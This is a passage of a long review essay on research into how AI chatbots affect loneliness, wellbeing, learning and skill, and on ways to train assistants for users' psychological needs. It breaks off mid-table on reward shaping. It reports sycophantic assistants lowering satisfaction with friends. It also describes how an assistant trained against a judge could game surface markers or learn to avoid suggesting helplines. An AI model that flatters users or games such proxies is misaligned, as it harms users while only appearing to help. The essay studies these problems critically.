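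Over the four weeks, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues warn, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end of the study. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation, and lonely people may talk for longer. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, which helps, but that can't account for people who became lonely during the study and then talked more, such as someone who used ChatGPT every night after his girlfriend left him in the second week.

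Even the comparison of voice with text is less certain than it seems. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed. But the voices also made people use the chatbot for longer, about six minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with just over four by text. Six minutes is typical for someone using the expressive voice, but someone who types for that long may be unusually keen on the chatbot. Adjusting for time means comparing these people, which brings back the kind of difference that random assignment had removed.

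*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that found clearer harm from sycophancy. The trial assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks, whereas Cheng and colleagues studied single conversations.

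People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version than to the others. But by the end of the trial, the three versions did not differ in their effect on people's general feelings. People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), although they spent just as much time with other people.

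Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant changed what people compared their friends with. In the neutral group, people felt noticeably better understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, this gap nearly closed, and its narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. If this is right, the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends, whose company was no worse than before. Similarly, the cellist's standard, rather than her career, kept her rating at four. On the simplest life-satisfaction theory, the drop is still a loss. On Sumner's version, it matters whether people would still hold their friends to this standard if they knew the AI had been instructed to agree with its users.

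The effect on social satisfaction comes from an exploratory analysis, though the researchers planned it in advance. They chose topics where support could be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so a sycophantic assistant may do less harm in ordinary use. Because the main comparisons are between versions of the AI, the result doesn't show whether a neutral assistant is better for people's social lives than no assistant.

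*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, found that people felt closer to an AI with every session, whether or not it was personalised. The 992 participants discussed their relationships with the AI for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues had also found that giving the model a memory made no difference to people's emotional or social health.

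None of the five main questions in the DeepMind trial was about mood, loneliness or life satisfaction. Its most relevant result for wellbeing is that people with the first two versions became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while people whose AI had the questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Becoming less comfortable asking for advice could eventually weaken people's relationships. But the trial had no group without an AI, lasted five days, and did not measure whether people stopped asking their friends.

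### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

A smaller trial comes closer to comparing a chatbot with nothing. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a two-week study of 296 students in their first semester at university. A third of the students only wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The others exchanged daily messages, either with a randomly chosen fellow student or with Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had designed to listen, show care and accept people's feelings.

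Students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on the fifteenth day. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who messaged another student, and by about 2% in each of the groups that messaged Sam or kept a journal. Sam did improve students' mood at the time. They felt less negative after chatting with it than after writing in the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the university where Li works.

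Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but relieved loneliness less, which suggests that feeling cared for isn't enough. Students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. This fits self-determination theory, in which relatedness includes mattering to someone else. But the trial doesn't test this explanation, because the researchers didn't vary how much support students could give.

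A fellow student also has practical advantages over a chatbot, such as being able to meet for lunch. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the human pairs met briefly in person before they began, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. The stranger was therefore a possible new friend on the same campus. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. Dunn suggests that a chatbot might do more for people with fewer chances to meet anyone, such as isolated elderly people.

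The trial is good evidence that messaging another student helps more than messaging a chatbot. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot does nothing for loneliness, because with about a hundred students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Nearly everyone in these trials talked to an AI because a researcher asked them to, often about a set topic. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that took assistants away from people who already used them. Between May and July 2026, researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks (306 people) or one day (319 people). A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent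 from any device.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, those who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 for this reduction, so the true effect could be close to zero. Those who abstained also met more people face to face and reported more social support, while working about as much as before.

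Neither their mood nor their score on a broader measure of psychological wellbeing reliably improved. How much they benefited from the two weeks therefore depends on the conception of wellbeing. A hedonist would see little gain beyond the relief from loneliness. On an objective-list theory that includes friendship, more time with other people may be good for them even if they feel no more cheerful, provided those people matter to them.

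Zhao and colleagues suggest that people take small requests for help to assistants instead of to each other. During the two weeks, some people asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of written comments mentioned this, and about as many people reported little or no change in their social lives as reported an improvement. The heaviest daily users also gained no more than lighter users, which is surprising if ChatGPT was taking up time they would otherwise have spent with people. Those who had held an account for longer did gain more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking anyone else.

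The two groups also differed in ways that could have influenced the result. People could earn $80 for giving up AI for two weeks, compared with $5.71 for a single day. They also knew which group they were in, and someone who has just gone two weeks without a chatbot may expect to have become more sociable and answer accordingly. About 86% of the two-week group finished the main study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If unusually contented people left the one-day group, the remaining members would look lonelier. A statistical correction for dropout gave similar estimates, but it could only use what the researchers knew about the people who left.

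Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, which suggests that the effect lasted beyond the period of abstinence. It doesn't show that the benefit had grown, because only 442 people answered and the uncertainty around both figures is wide. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no statistically significant difference between the groups.

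An average effect also may not apply to everyone. At the moment, the assistant does the programming student's exercises while she spends the evening with friends. Two weeks without it could easily leave her studying alone in her room, though she might instead ask a classmate about her loop and become friends with them.

### Therapy chatbots

Chatbots built to treat mental illness have had some larger effects. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot based on a language model, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among participants with depression, those who used Therabot for four weeks saw their depressive symptoms fall about 0.8 standard deviations more than those on a waiting list.

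A chatbot can easily do better than a waiting list, because people on the list know they are getting nothing. In a 2021 trial with 181 Argentine students, Maria Carolina Klos and colleagues compared an older chatbot, Tess, with an electronic book about depression. After eight weeks, they found no significant difference in depression or anxiety between the two groups. But most of the students had dropped out by then, so this is weak evidence that Tess was no better than the book.

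We can't infer much about general assistants from either result. Heinz's team chose people with symptoms, who had more room to improve than most people who ask ChatGPT for help with a letter. The researchers built Therabot around established treatments, and staff monitored its messages. The trial measured symptoms, and someone can recover from depression and still have no friends or purpose. A company therefore can't cite Therabot as evidence that its own assistant is good for users.

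### Minutes and weeks

Four of the trials measured people right after a conversation and again at the end of several weeks. The table shows how the first group in each comparison did relative to the second.

| Trial | Comparison | Right after a conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | Lower wellbeing score | No reliable difference after two to three weeks |
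| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold AI | Better mood | No reliable difference in emotional or social health after four weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral AI | Felt better | No difference in general feelings after three weeks, but less satisfaction with social life |
| Li | Chatbot or journal | Less negative mood | No difference in loneliness after two weeks |

A developer who looked only at the third column would choose hobbies over advice, warmth over coldness and sycophancy over neutrality. The last column shows no detectable difference from the first two choices and suggests that choosing sycophancy would be a mistake. How people feel just after a conversation is therefore a poor guide to how they will be a few weeks later, and can make the conversation seem better or worse for them than it turns out to be. The people who discussed their problems, for example, felt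 worse than the hobby group at first but were no worse off later.

The contrast is partly due to the measures. Mood ratings can change within minutes, while loneliness scales measure something that changes more slowly, so a short conversation was more likely to affect mood. But Kirk and colleagues used the same mood rating throughout, and the advantage of a warm AI still shrank as people got used to it. This looks like hedonic adaptation, and it means that even a developer who cared only about pleasant conversations should be wary of ratings from new users.

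Life satisfaction is the largest gap in this evidence. None of these trials of general assistants reports people's judgement of their lives as a whole as a separate main result. Luettgau and colleagues asked about it but merged the answers into their single score, and Ibrahim and colleagues' question about social interactions covers only one part of life. A null result wouldn't mean much yet either, because that judgement is so hard to change. The longest of these trials followed people for about five weeks, which is enough time for them to miss an assistant or get bored with it, but too little to learn whether its advice about a job was right.

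## What studies show about competence and autonomy

To find out whether the programming student has learned to write a loop, someone has to give her an exercise to do without the assistant, because a mood questionnaire can't show this. Researchers have run a number of experiments in which some people practise with an AI and others without one, and everyone then takes a test without AI. The results matter most to eudaimonic accounts and to the need for competence, because they show what people can do and not just how capable they feel.

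### Two assistants in a mathematics class

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, students practised problems and then took a test without AI.

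One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT instructed to act as a mathematics tutor. The third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not answers. Its instructions included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

Students' grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the textbook group, which had no AI. On the test, however, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, so the hints largely prevented the harm, but the students learned no more from their practice than they would have from their textbooks.

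Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the test. If asked how much the assistant had taught them, both groups would have given the wrong answer.

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" by asking it for answers. This is plausible, but comparing the two assistants doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because GPT Tutor was also given the correct solutions, and GPT-4 often made mistakes in school mathematics in 2023. Today's models rarely do, which removes one possible source of harm but makes copying more tempting, so a repeat of the experiment might find a larger or a smaller effect. The students were also tested right after practice, so the results can't show how a year with either assistant would affect them.

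Students have learned more with other AI tutors. In 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues published a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, each of whom learned one topic in class and another from an AI tutor at home. On tests immediately afterwards, students gained more than twice as much from the tutor, usually in less time, and they reported feeling more engaged and motivated. The class used active teaching methods, which usually work better than lectures. But each student had only one lesson with the tutor, and the extra engagement and motivation may fade as the novelty wears off.

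*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes another positive result. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants access to an assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, which would put the average person with access ahead of about 61% of those without it. Most of the gain remained a week later.

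### Learning to program with help

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran an experiment closer to our student's situation. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a programming library (ready-made code that other programs can call on) they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. With so few people, the real difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The assistant did not reliably save time either.

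Shen and Tamkin did this work at Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to hope for such a result. The result is also striking because the participants could already program. Even working programmers become learners again when they pick up something new.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 students writing C programs. On the third task, students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and those with ChatGPT for 5.9. Students without AI scored higher on a quiz about the content, both straight afterwards and two days later. The first quiz question asked them to recall a line of the code they had handed in.

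| | Without AI (26 students) | With ChatGPT (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a line accurately, same day | 85% | 48% |
| Could not recall any line, same day | 4% | 24% |
| Recalled a line accurately, 48 hours later | 65% | 45% |
| Could not recall any line, 48 hours later | 4% | 41% |

People naturally remember what they have typed, but remembering a line doesn't mean they can write a new one. The students without AI also spent nearly twice as long on the third task, which may explain part of their advantage. Perhaps a student who finished in six minutes and then tried another exercise herself would learn just as much, but our student goes out with her friends instead.

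An older experiment shows that beginners can still learn to program when they practise with generated code. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) followed 69 young people aged 10 to 17 who were new to this kind of programming. About half could use Codex, then a code-generating model, while they practised. When both groups wrote programs without it a day later, the Codex group scored 61% and the other group 63%. After a week the Codex group was ahead, by 59% to 50% at writing programs and 48% to 35% at changing existing ones, but chance could easily explain gaps this large in such a small sample.

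After they wrote each program, with or without Codex, the young people in this experiment had to change it by hand to do something slightly different, which our student doesn't have to do. Someone who has to alter a loop must work out what it does, even if a machine wrote it. The experiment did not vary this requirement, so we can't be sure that it protected their learning, but a teacher or an assistant could easily ask students to do the same.

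### Answers and explanations

Several research teams have compared people who had an assistant to see who learned most. Shen and Tamkin studied recordings of the engineers' screens. Those who handed the work over to the AI tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who stayed involved, for example by asking how the code worked, tended to score about as well as the people who had no AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were largest among people who asked for explanations of concepts. People who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

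The review also describes a set of trials from 2026 with 1,222 participants. Assistance improved their work while they had it, but when they later worked without it, they scored about 0.42 standard deviations lower than people who had never had it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

The participants chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations protects people's skills. Perhaps the people who asked for explanations were more curious than those who asked for answers, and would have learned more from a textbook too.

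In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, and people who had not solved 3.86. But those who asked may have been finding the puzzles harder already. The researchers used a statistical model to separate people's initial ability from what they gained, and they also randomly varied how much it cost to ask. Comparing people who faced low and high costs would be more convincing than comparing those who asked with those who didn't. Regardless of who asked, people's scores while they had the AI overstated what they could do alone a few minutes later.

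The same problem arises over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with nothing to stop them using AI. Some of them went on to elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao points out that two programmers can submit the same code even if only one of them could have written it unaided. The records are consistent with the supervised contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding people who use it instead of practising. The study is observational, but it suggests that a supervised test can reveal a difference in ability that isn't visible in finished work.

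Bastani and colleagues' experiment remains the best evidence that the assistant's behaviour matters, because the students did not choose between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. Together with the other studies, which show a similar pattern, it makes it fairly likely that many learners will end up less able if an assistant finishes exercises on request than if it makes them do some of the thinking. The size of the difference is uncertain, and these studies give no evidence that getting an answer leaves people worse off if they have no wish to learn.

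### Interest and effort

Someone may also learn less because she stops wanting to do the work. Intrinsic motivation is interest in an activity for its own sake, and according to self-determination theory, it depends heavily on autonomy and competence.

In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues published four online experiments with more than 3,500 people. Some people did a first task, such as drafting an email, with an AI, and others did it alone. Everyone then did a different task alone. The AI improved the first piece of work but not the second. People who moved from working with the AI to working alone felt more in control, but also more bored and less interested in the task.

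Self-determination theorists would expect people who feel more in control to become more interested, not less. One explanation is that the second task seemed dull by comparison because the AI had made the first one quick and easy. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that a sycophantic assistant affects people's view of their friends in a similar way. The experiments measured interest within minutes, so they don't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lose interest in their jobs over time.

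Studies of longer or different tasks have had other results. The review describes a trial by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote and revised essays. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned, whether they could apply it elsewhere, or their intrinsic motivation. People using it also checked their own progress less often, which Fan and colleagues call "metacognitive laziness". In the trials with 1,222 people, however, those who had used an AI gave up more readily once they had to work without it.

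People's effort may also depend on whether they think anyone will see it. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026), 148 people learned to make pictures with code. Claude wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told a third of the participants that it came from a human teaching assistant. Those who believed this spent longer on the work than people who waited equally long for feedback they knew was from an AI (d = 0.61). The result narrowly missed the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes.

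Nearly half of those who heard the false story did not believe it, and these sceptics wrote simpler programs than people who got honestly labelled AI feedback. The researchers could not assign belief, so believers and sceptics may have differed in other ways. Still, an assistant that posed as a person to motivate learners would be dishonest, and many learners might not believe it and might do simpler work as a result.

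### Six months with Claude

People in all these experiments worked on tasks that somebody else had chosen. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers people who used Claude for their own purposes. The company surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage records. It asked about life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge (how well people know their own views and reasons) and relationships.

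Three of the four scores hardly changed over the six months, but capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed account on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the largest fall on any single statement, 0.12, was for building new skills and knowledge. A person can lower that rating because she is learning more slowly than in March, even if she has lost no ability. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. It also notes that many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make them feel less capable for a while.

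The capability questions measure how competent people feel. In separate interviews, 535 people described 1,221 changes in particular skills, most of them welcome. Four in five people said they had improved or gained a skill, and 15% said a skill had got worse. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 reported a decline, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. The skills in decline included coding, writing, independent thinking, close reading and memory.

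However, many of the gains would disappear without the AI. Anthropic classified 69% of descriptions of new skills as involving reliance on it, compared with 39% of descriptions of improvements in existing skills. Of 125 descriptions of writing code line by line, 31% presented the skill as newly acquired, 32% as something the person now left to AI, and 17% as getting worse. Presumably, beginners had gained access to programming, while people who could already program were practising less.

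People who had handed a skill over to AI, or felt that one of their skills had declined, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. If so, a drop in self-rated capability is an unreliable sign of lost skills, because the people who rely most on the assistant may never report one.

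The survey also found that people who rated themselves as more capable were more likely to hand tasks to Claude outright than to work through them with it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who handed over the work learned least. Both results can be true. A senior engineer may delegate because she is already good at the job, while someone who delegates before learning it may never become good at it. But a company that used only the survey might conclude that delegation makes people more capable.

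### Using AI on purpose

Anthropic's most widely reported finding concerns "intentionality", a score for how deliberately people use AI, which covers choice, control and habit. Intentionality is close to autonomy in self-determination theory but applies only to AI use. About 86% of people said that using AI was a deliberate choice and 76% that they could control how much they used it, but 38% sometimes used it out of habit rather than need. Agreement with the first two statements fell over the six months, although the overall intentionality score did not change reliably.

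People with higher intentionality tended to score higher on all four measures of wellbeing, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. So intentionality accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge and 3% of the variation in life satisfaction. The links with capability and life satisfaction weakened after Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything.

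The link with self-knowledge may be partly due to overlap between the questions. One asked whether people rely on their own judgement to make decisions, which is similar to asking whether they use AI deliberately. However, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Phoenix, gives the reliability of the questionnaires as only 0.60 to 0.69. If both reliabilities were 0.65, correcting for random error would raise the correlation with self-knowledge to about 0.55.

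Time spent on the Claude.ai website or app, the number of active days and the number of conversations barely correlated with any of the four scores. Heavier users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but they may also have been better paid.

These results are reassuring about the difference between moderate and heavy users, but they can't show how using Claude affects people compared with not using it. Nobody in the survey had given it up, and people who found it bad for them may have cancelled before March. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up assistants reduced loneliness, but heavy users gained no more than lighter ones. So a survey of current users could show no link with the amount of use even if everyone would be a little better off without the product.

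The results also don't show that deliberate use makes people's lives better. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reported that how people use AI influences wellbeing more than how long they spend on it. But people with plenty of friends to ask may use AI more deliberately for that reason than lonely people, who may open it from habit because they have no one else to ask. Anthropic says it cannot tell which way the influence runs.

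The survey also had no comparison group, only 28% of the original participants answered the second time, and nobody tested their skills. Anthropic wrote its own questions, although the public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem told Al Jazeera that it would have been fairly easy to use established ones (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). The psychologist Christopher Ferguson noted the conflict of interest but said the findings matched what he had seen himself. The conflict matters most for the result about amount of use, since a company that sells access to an assistant has an interest in finding that heavy use does no harm. It is less of a reason to doubt the fall in how capable participants felt, which Anthropic had no motive to invent.

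Some people used AI willingly, and others felt they had no choice. One interviewee missed writing code by hand but thought there was no going back. Phoenix reports that people who scored highest for this kind of resignation rated their life satisfaction nearly a point lower, and their relationships about a point lower, than people who scored lowest. Both are large gaps on a five-point scale. Resignation may lower people's wellbeing by frustrating their autonomy, but unhappy people may also be more resigned about many things, including AI.

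### How students describe losing control

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) examines what relying on AI feels like. The researchers studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who spent a term designing and building a web application in teams, in a course that encouraged them to use AI. The researchers gave them three surveys and held four focus groups.

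Some students described a gradual loss of control. They let the AI make design decisions, and then it wrote code they could not evaluate. Eventually they had a program they had created but did not understand, so they had to rely on the AI even more. They felt ashamed of needing it and frustrated when it misled them, and one student called it an "intelligent gaslighter". They also felt disconnected from the work.

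These students gave the AI its instructions, and nobody stopped them from writing the code themselves, yet they did not feel they were acting freely. Cassee and colleagues explain this with self-determination theory. Deadlines the students did not control undermined their autonomy, and working beside an AI that seemed to know more than they did made them feel less competent. They also had to use unfamiliar technology, which made the AI's output harder to judge.

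Other students kept or regained control by having the AI work in small steps that they could test, editing its plans before it wrote code, and asking it to explain what it had written. Some said that more relaxed deadlines, along with a lecture and a lab session on working with AI, had helped. If they are right, part of the remedy lay with the course rather than the assistant, since hints are of little use to students facing an imminent deadline.

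The study shows that reliance can feel like this but doesn't measure how often it does. It covers one course with no comparison group, and the themes are the researchers' interpretation of what students said. Cassee and colleagues also mention a larger study, in which Salomon and colleagues surveyed 349 students on team projects and interviewed 24. Those students turned to AI before asking their teammates, which reduced direct collaboration. Relying on an assistant at work may therefore affect relatedness as well as competence, as Zhao and colleagues suspect it does at home.

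In their own words, students described a loss of judgement that the surveys' fixed-choice questions did not detect. Measuring an assistant's effect on autonomy with a few statements and a five-point scale could miss the same kind of loss.

### Need satisfaction itself

Only a few studies of AI have measured need satisfaction directly. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, cite two that compared classes with and without AI. Students in the classes with AI reported that their needs for autonomy and competence were better met, with a much smaller gain in relatedness. This is encouraging, but the studies again measured how competent students felt, and students who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done.

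Vu and colleagues tested whether students respond differently to a tutor they believe is human than to one they believe is an AI. Each of 27 beginners in computer science had two tutoring sessions by text, one supposedly with a human and one with an AI, but the same person tutored them both times. Students gave the "human" higher typical ratings for autonomy support, relatedness and enjoyment, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With 27 students, only a large difference would have reached significance. In interviews, many students doubted that an AI could really care about them. Some worked harder for the human tutor, while others worried about making mistakes in front of one.

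This experiment changed what students believed about the tutor but not the tutoring. Bastani and colleagues changed the tutoring instead, but they measured mathematics performance rather than need satisfaction. None of these studies tested an assistant that its developers had trained to support autonomy, competence and relatedness, so they don't show whether such an assistant would improve people's need satisfaction, or whether any improvement would make their lives better months later. The assistant might not improve need satisfaction if learners resented hints when they wanted answers. It might also improve need satisfaction and still fail learners, if they came to feel capable and well supported but could do no more on their own than before.

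## How an assistant could be trained and tested for wellbeing

Developers have to train assistants now, while philosophers still disagree about what wellbeing is. They could choose need support as a working target and train assistants to help people meet their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. The argument is that most people, whatever their conception of wellbeing, will agree that meeting these needs is good for someone. An observer can also recognise need support in a conversation without waiting to see how the user's life turns out. And training an assistant for need support should distort its behaviour less than training it for approval.

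### Where the theories agree

Suppose a lonely widower asks an assistant how to join a choir. If he wants company, a desire theorist will say that joining is good for him. A hedonist will agree, expecting him to enjoy the singing, and an objective-list theorist will count the friendships as good in themselves. He will probably also be more satisfied with his life. A developer can train the assistant to help him without knowing which theory is true, much as a doctor can recommend exercise without a definition of health.

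Theorists agree less about competence. If the programming student only wants a biology degree and free evenings, a desire theorist sees no harm in the assistant giving her finished exercises, while a perfectionist might. Self-determination theory also has no method for weighing one need against another, so she can't use it to decide whether an evening of practice is better for her than an evening with friends. Its list of needs leaves out physical health, which a developer would have to add as a separate aim.

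Need support is therefore a reasonable default when an assistant knows little about someone, but what she says she wants is a better guide.

### Recognising support in a conversation

When a man talks to an assistant about leaving his job, it may take years to learn whether he was right to leave. But anyone who reads the conversation can see whether the assistant asked what he wanted from work, explained its reasoning, left him something to work out for himself, or suggested that he talk to his wife.

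However, the same response can support one person and not another. A working programmer who receives finished code may lose nothing, while our student loses a chance to practice, so the judge needs to know what each of them is trying to do. The judge also can't tell from a transcript that she can write a loop unless it includes an attempt she made without help.

Visible signs of support also only partly predict results. In the experiment in Turkish schools, a judge who checked whether each assistant gave hints would have picked the better one, but might have wrongly concluded that it taught students more than their textbooks did.

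The claim about distortion is the least certain. Replacing the user's rating with an outside judge's removes one cause of sycophancy, because the judge isn't the person being flattered. But training will increase whatever the judge mistakes for support. If the judge rewards offering choices, the assistant may add "it's entirely up to you" to every reply. If the judge rewards hints, the assistant may give an accountant in a hurry hints about a spreadsheet formula instead of the formula itself. Nobody will know whether these faults are milder than flattery until someone trains an assistant this way and follows its users.

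### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer a wellbeing mode in which the user picks the assistant's role. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. They argue that today's assistants nearly always act as concierges, even when another role would serve the user better.

As a concierge, the assistant would finish the student's loop. As a collaborator, it might write the first line and ask her what should happen next. As a coach, it might ask her to try the exercise before it showed her any code. Whenever it pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing a goal she had stated or the evidence. She could overrule it or change its role.

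A coach would also look for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. If it noticed one, it could continue the conversation more slowly, tell the user what it had noticed, ask whether she wanted a different kind of help, and suggest outside support if the problem got worse.

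This arrangement leaves the ordinary assistant unchanged, so people who want a quick answer can still get one. But the people who would benefit most from the coach may never choose it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 148 undergraduates and found that many would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot than with a coach. Our student is pleased with her finished exercises, so she has no obvious reason to look for another setting.

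A company could also create a coach by only changing its existing model's instructions. Anderson and colleagues doubt that this would last, because the instructions would work against the model's training to win short-term approval, but they don't test this. In the Turkish experiment, the assistant that gave hints was GPT-4 with special instructions, and it prevented most of the harm. Instructions can therefore be enough for one subject over a few sessions, but they may be less reliable when a user argues with the assistant for a month.

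### Three kinds of training signal

Suppose a woman asks an assistant every few days whether a man's vague messages mean that he likes her. "He's probably just busy" may be comforting and true each time, but hearing it for two months may lead her to put off asking herself whether he is interested at all. Anderson and colleagues use a similar case to show that comparing two single replies misses the effect of repeated replies, and they describe three kinds of signal that could capture more of that effect.

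The cheapest method is to have a judge score each reply for a set of markers. For example, the judge could check whether the reply helped the user tolerate uncertainty, invited her to consider the other person's point of view, or comforted her without endorsing her interpretation. Psychologists have linked some of these behaviours to wellbeing in people, but researchers would still have to check whether users benefit when an assistant uses them. The judge could also score how well each reply supports the user's psychological needs.

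A more expensive option is to train a second model, called a "value model", to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will turn out. After three replies, it could signal to the assistant that the conversation was going badly. But it would learn from records of past conversations, which can be misleading. An assistant probably suggests a helpline most often to people who are already in trouble, so the value model might learn that helplines lead to bad outcomes. Training the assistant on these predictions would then make it less likely to suggest helplines. Developers could reduce this problem by randomly varying the assistant's replies in safe cases and recording the outcomes.

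The most expensive training signal comes from comparing whole conversations by their results. Developers would ask people weeks later whether they regretted what they did or understood their situation better, and train the assistant to prefer the conversations with better results. Developers would not have to guess which reply made the difference. But thousands of people would have to answer the follow-up, and those who regret a decision may be less willing to reply. Most people in Anthropic's survey did not answer its second round.

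Kumar and colleagues' work suggests a simpler improvement, which is to ask raters a different question. They recruited people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to rank replies to posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters ranked human comments that an AI had polished highest for overall effectiveness, but polished GPT-4o replies highest for long-term benefit. The choice of question could therefore change how an assistant trained on the rankings behaves. But raters can only predict long-term benefit, and the study did not follow anyone who took the advice.

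### A hint or the answer

If the reward arrives only at the end of a long conversation, it is hard to tell which replies earned it. One remedy is potential-based shaping, which Anderson and colleagues take from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and two colleagues. It gives the assistant some of the reward earlier without changing which behaviour is best overall.

The method starts with a number Φ(s), the "potential", for each situation *s* that a conversation can reach. A high potential means that the situation looks promising. When a reply moves the conversation from situation *s* to situation *s′*, the algorithm adds this amount to the reward for that step:

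γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward is worth 10% less for each step the assistant waits for it.

Suppose our student is stuck on a loop, and the assistant can give her a hint or the answer. A week later she takes a test without the assistant. She does well if she got the hint and badly if she got the answer. The developer cares about competence, so the final reward is 10 if she does well and 2 if she does badly. The potential is 4 when she is stuck and 0 after the test. The potentials in between are guesses about how well she is doing.

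| Step | Original reward | Φ before | Φ after | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint: she gets a hint | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 |
| Hint: she writes the loop | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 |
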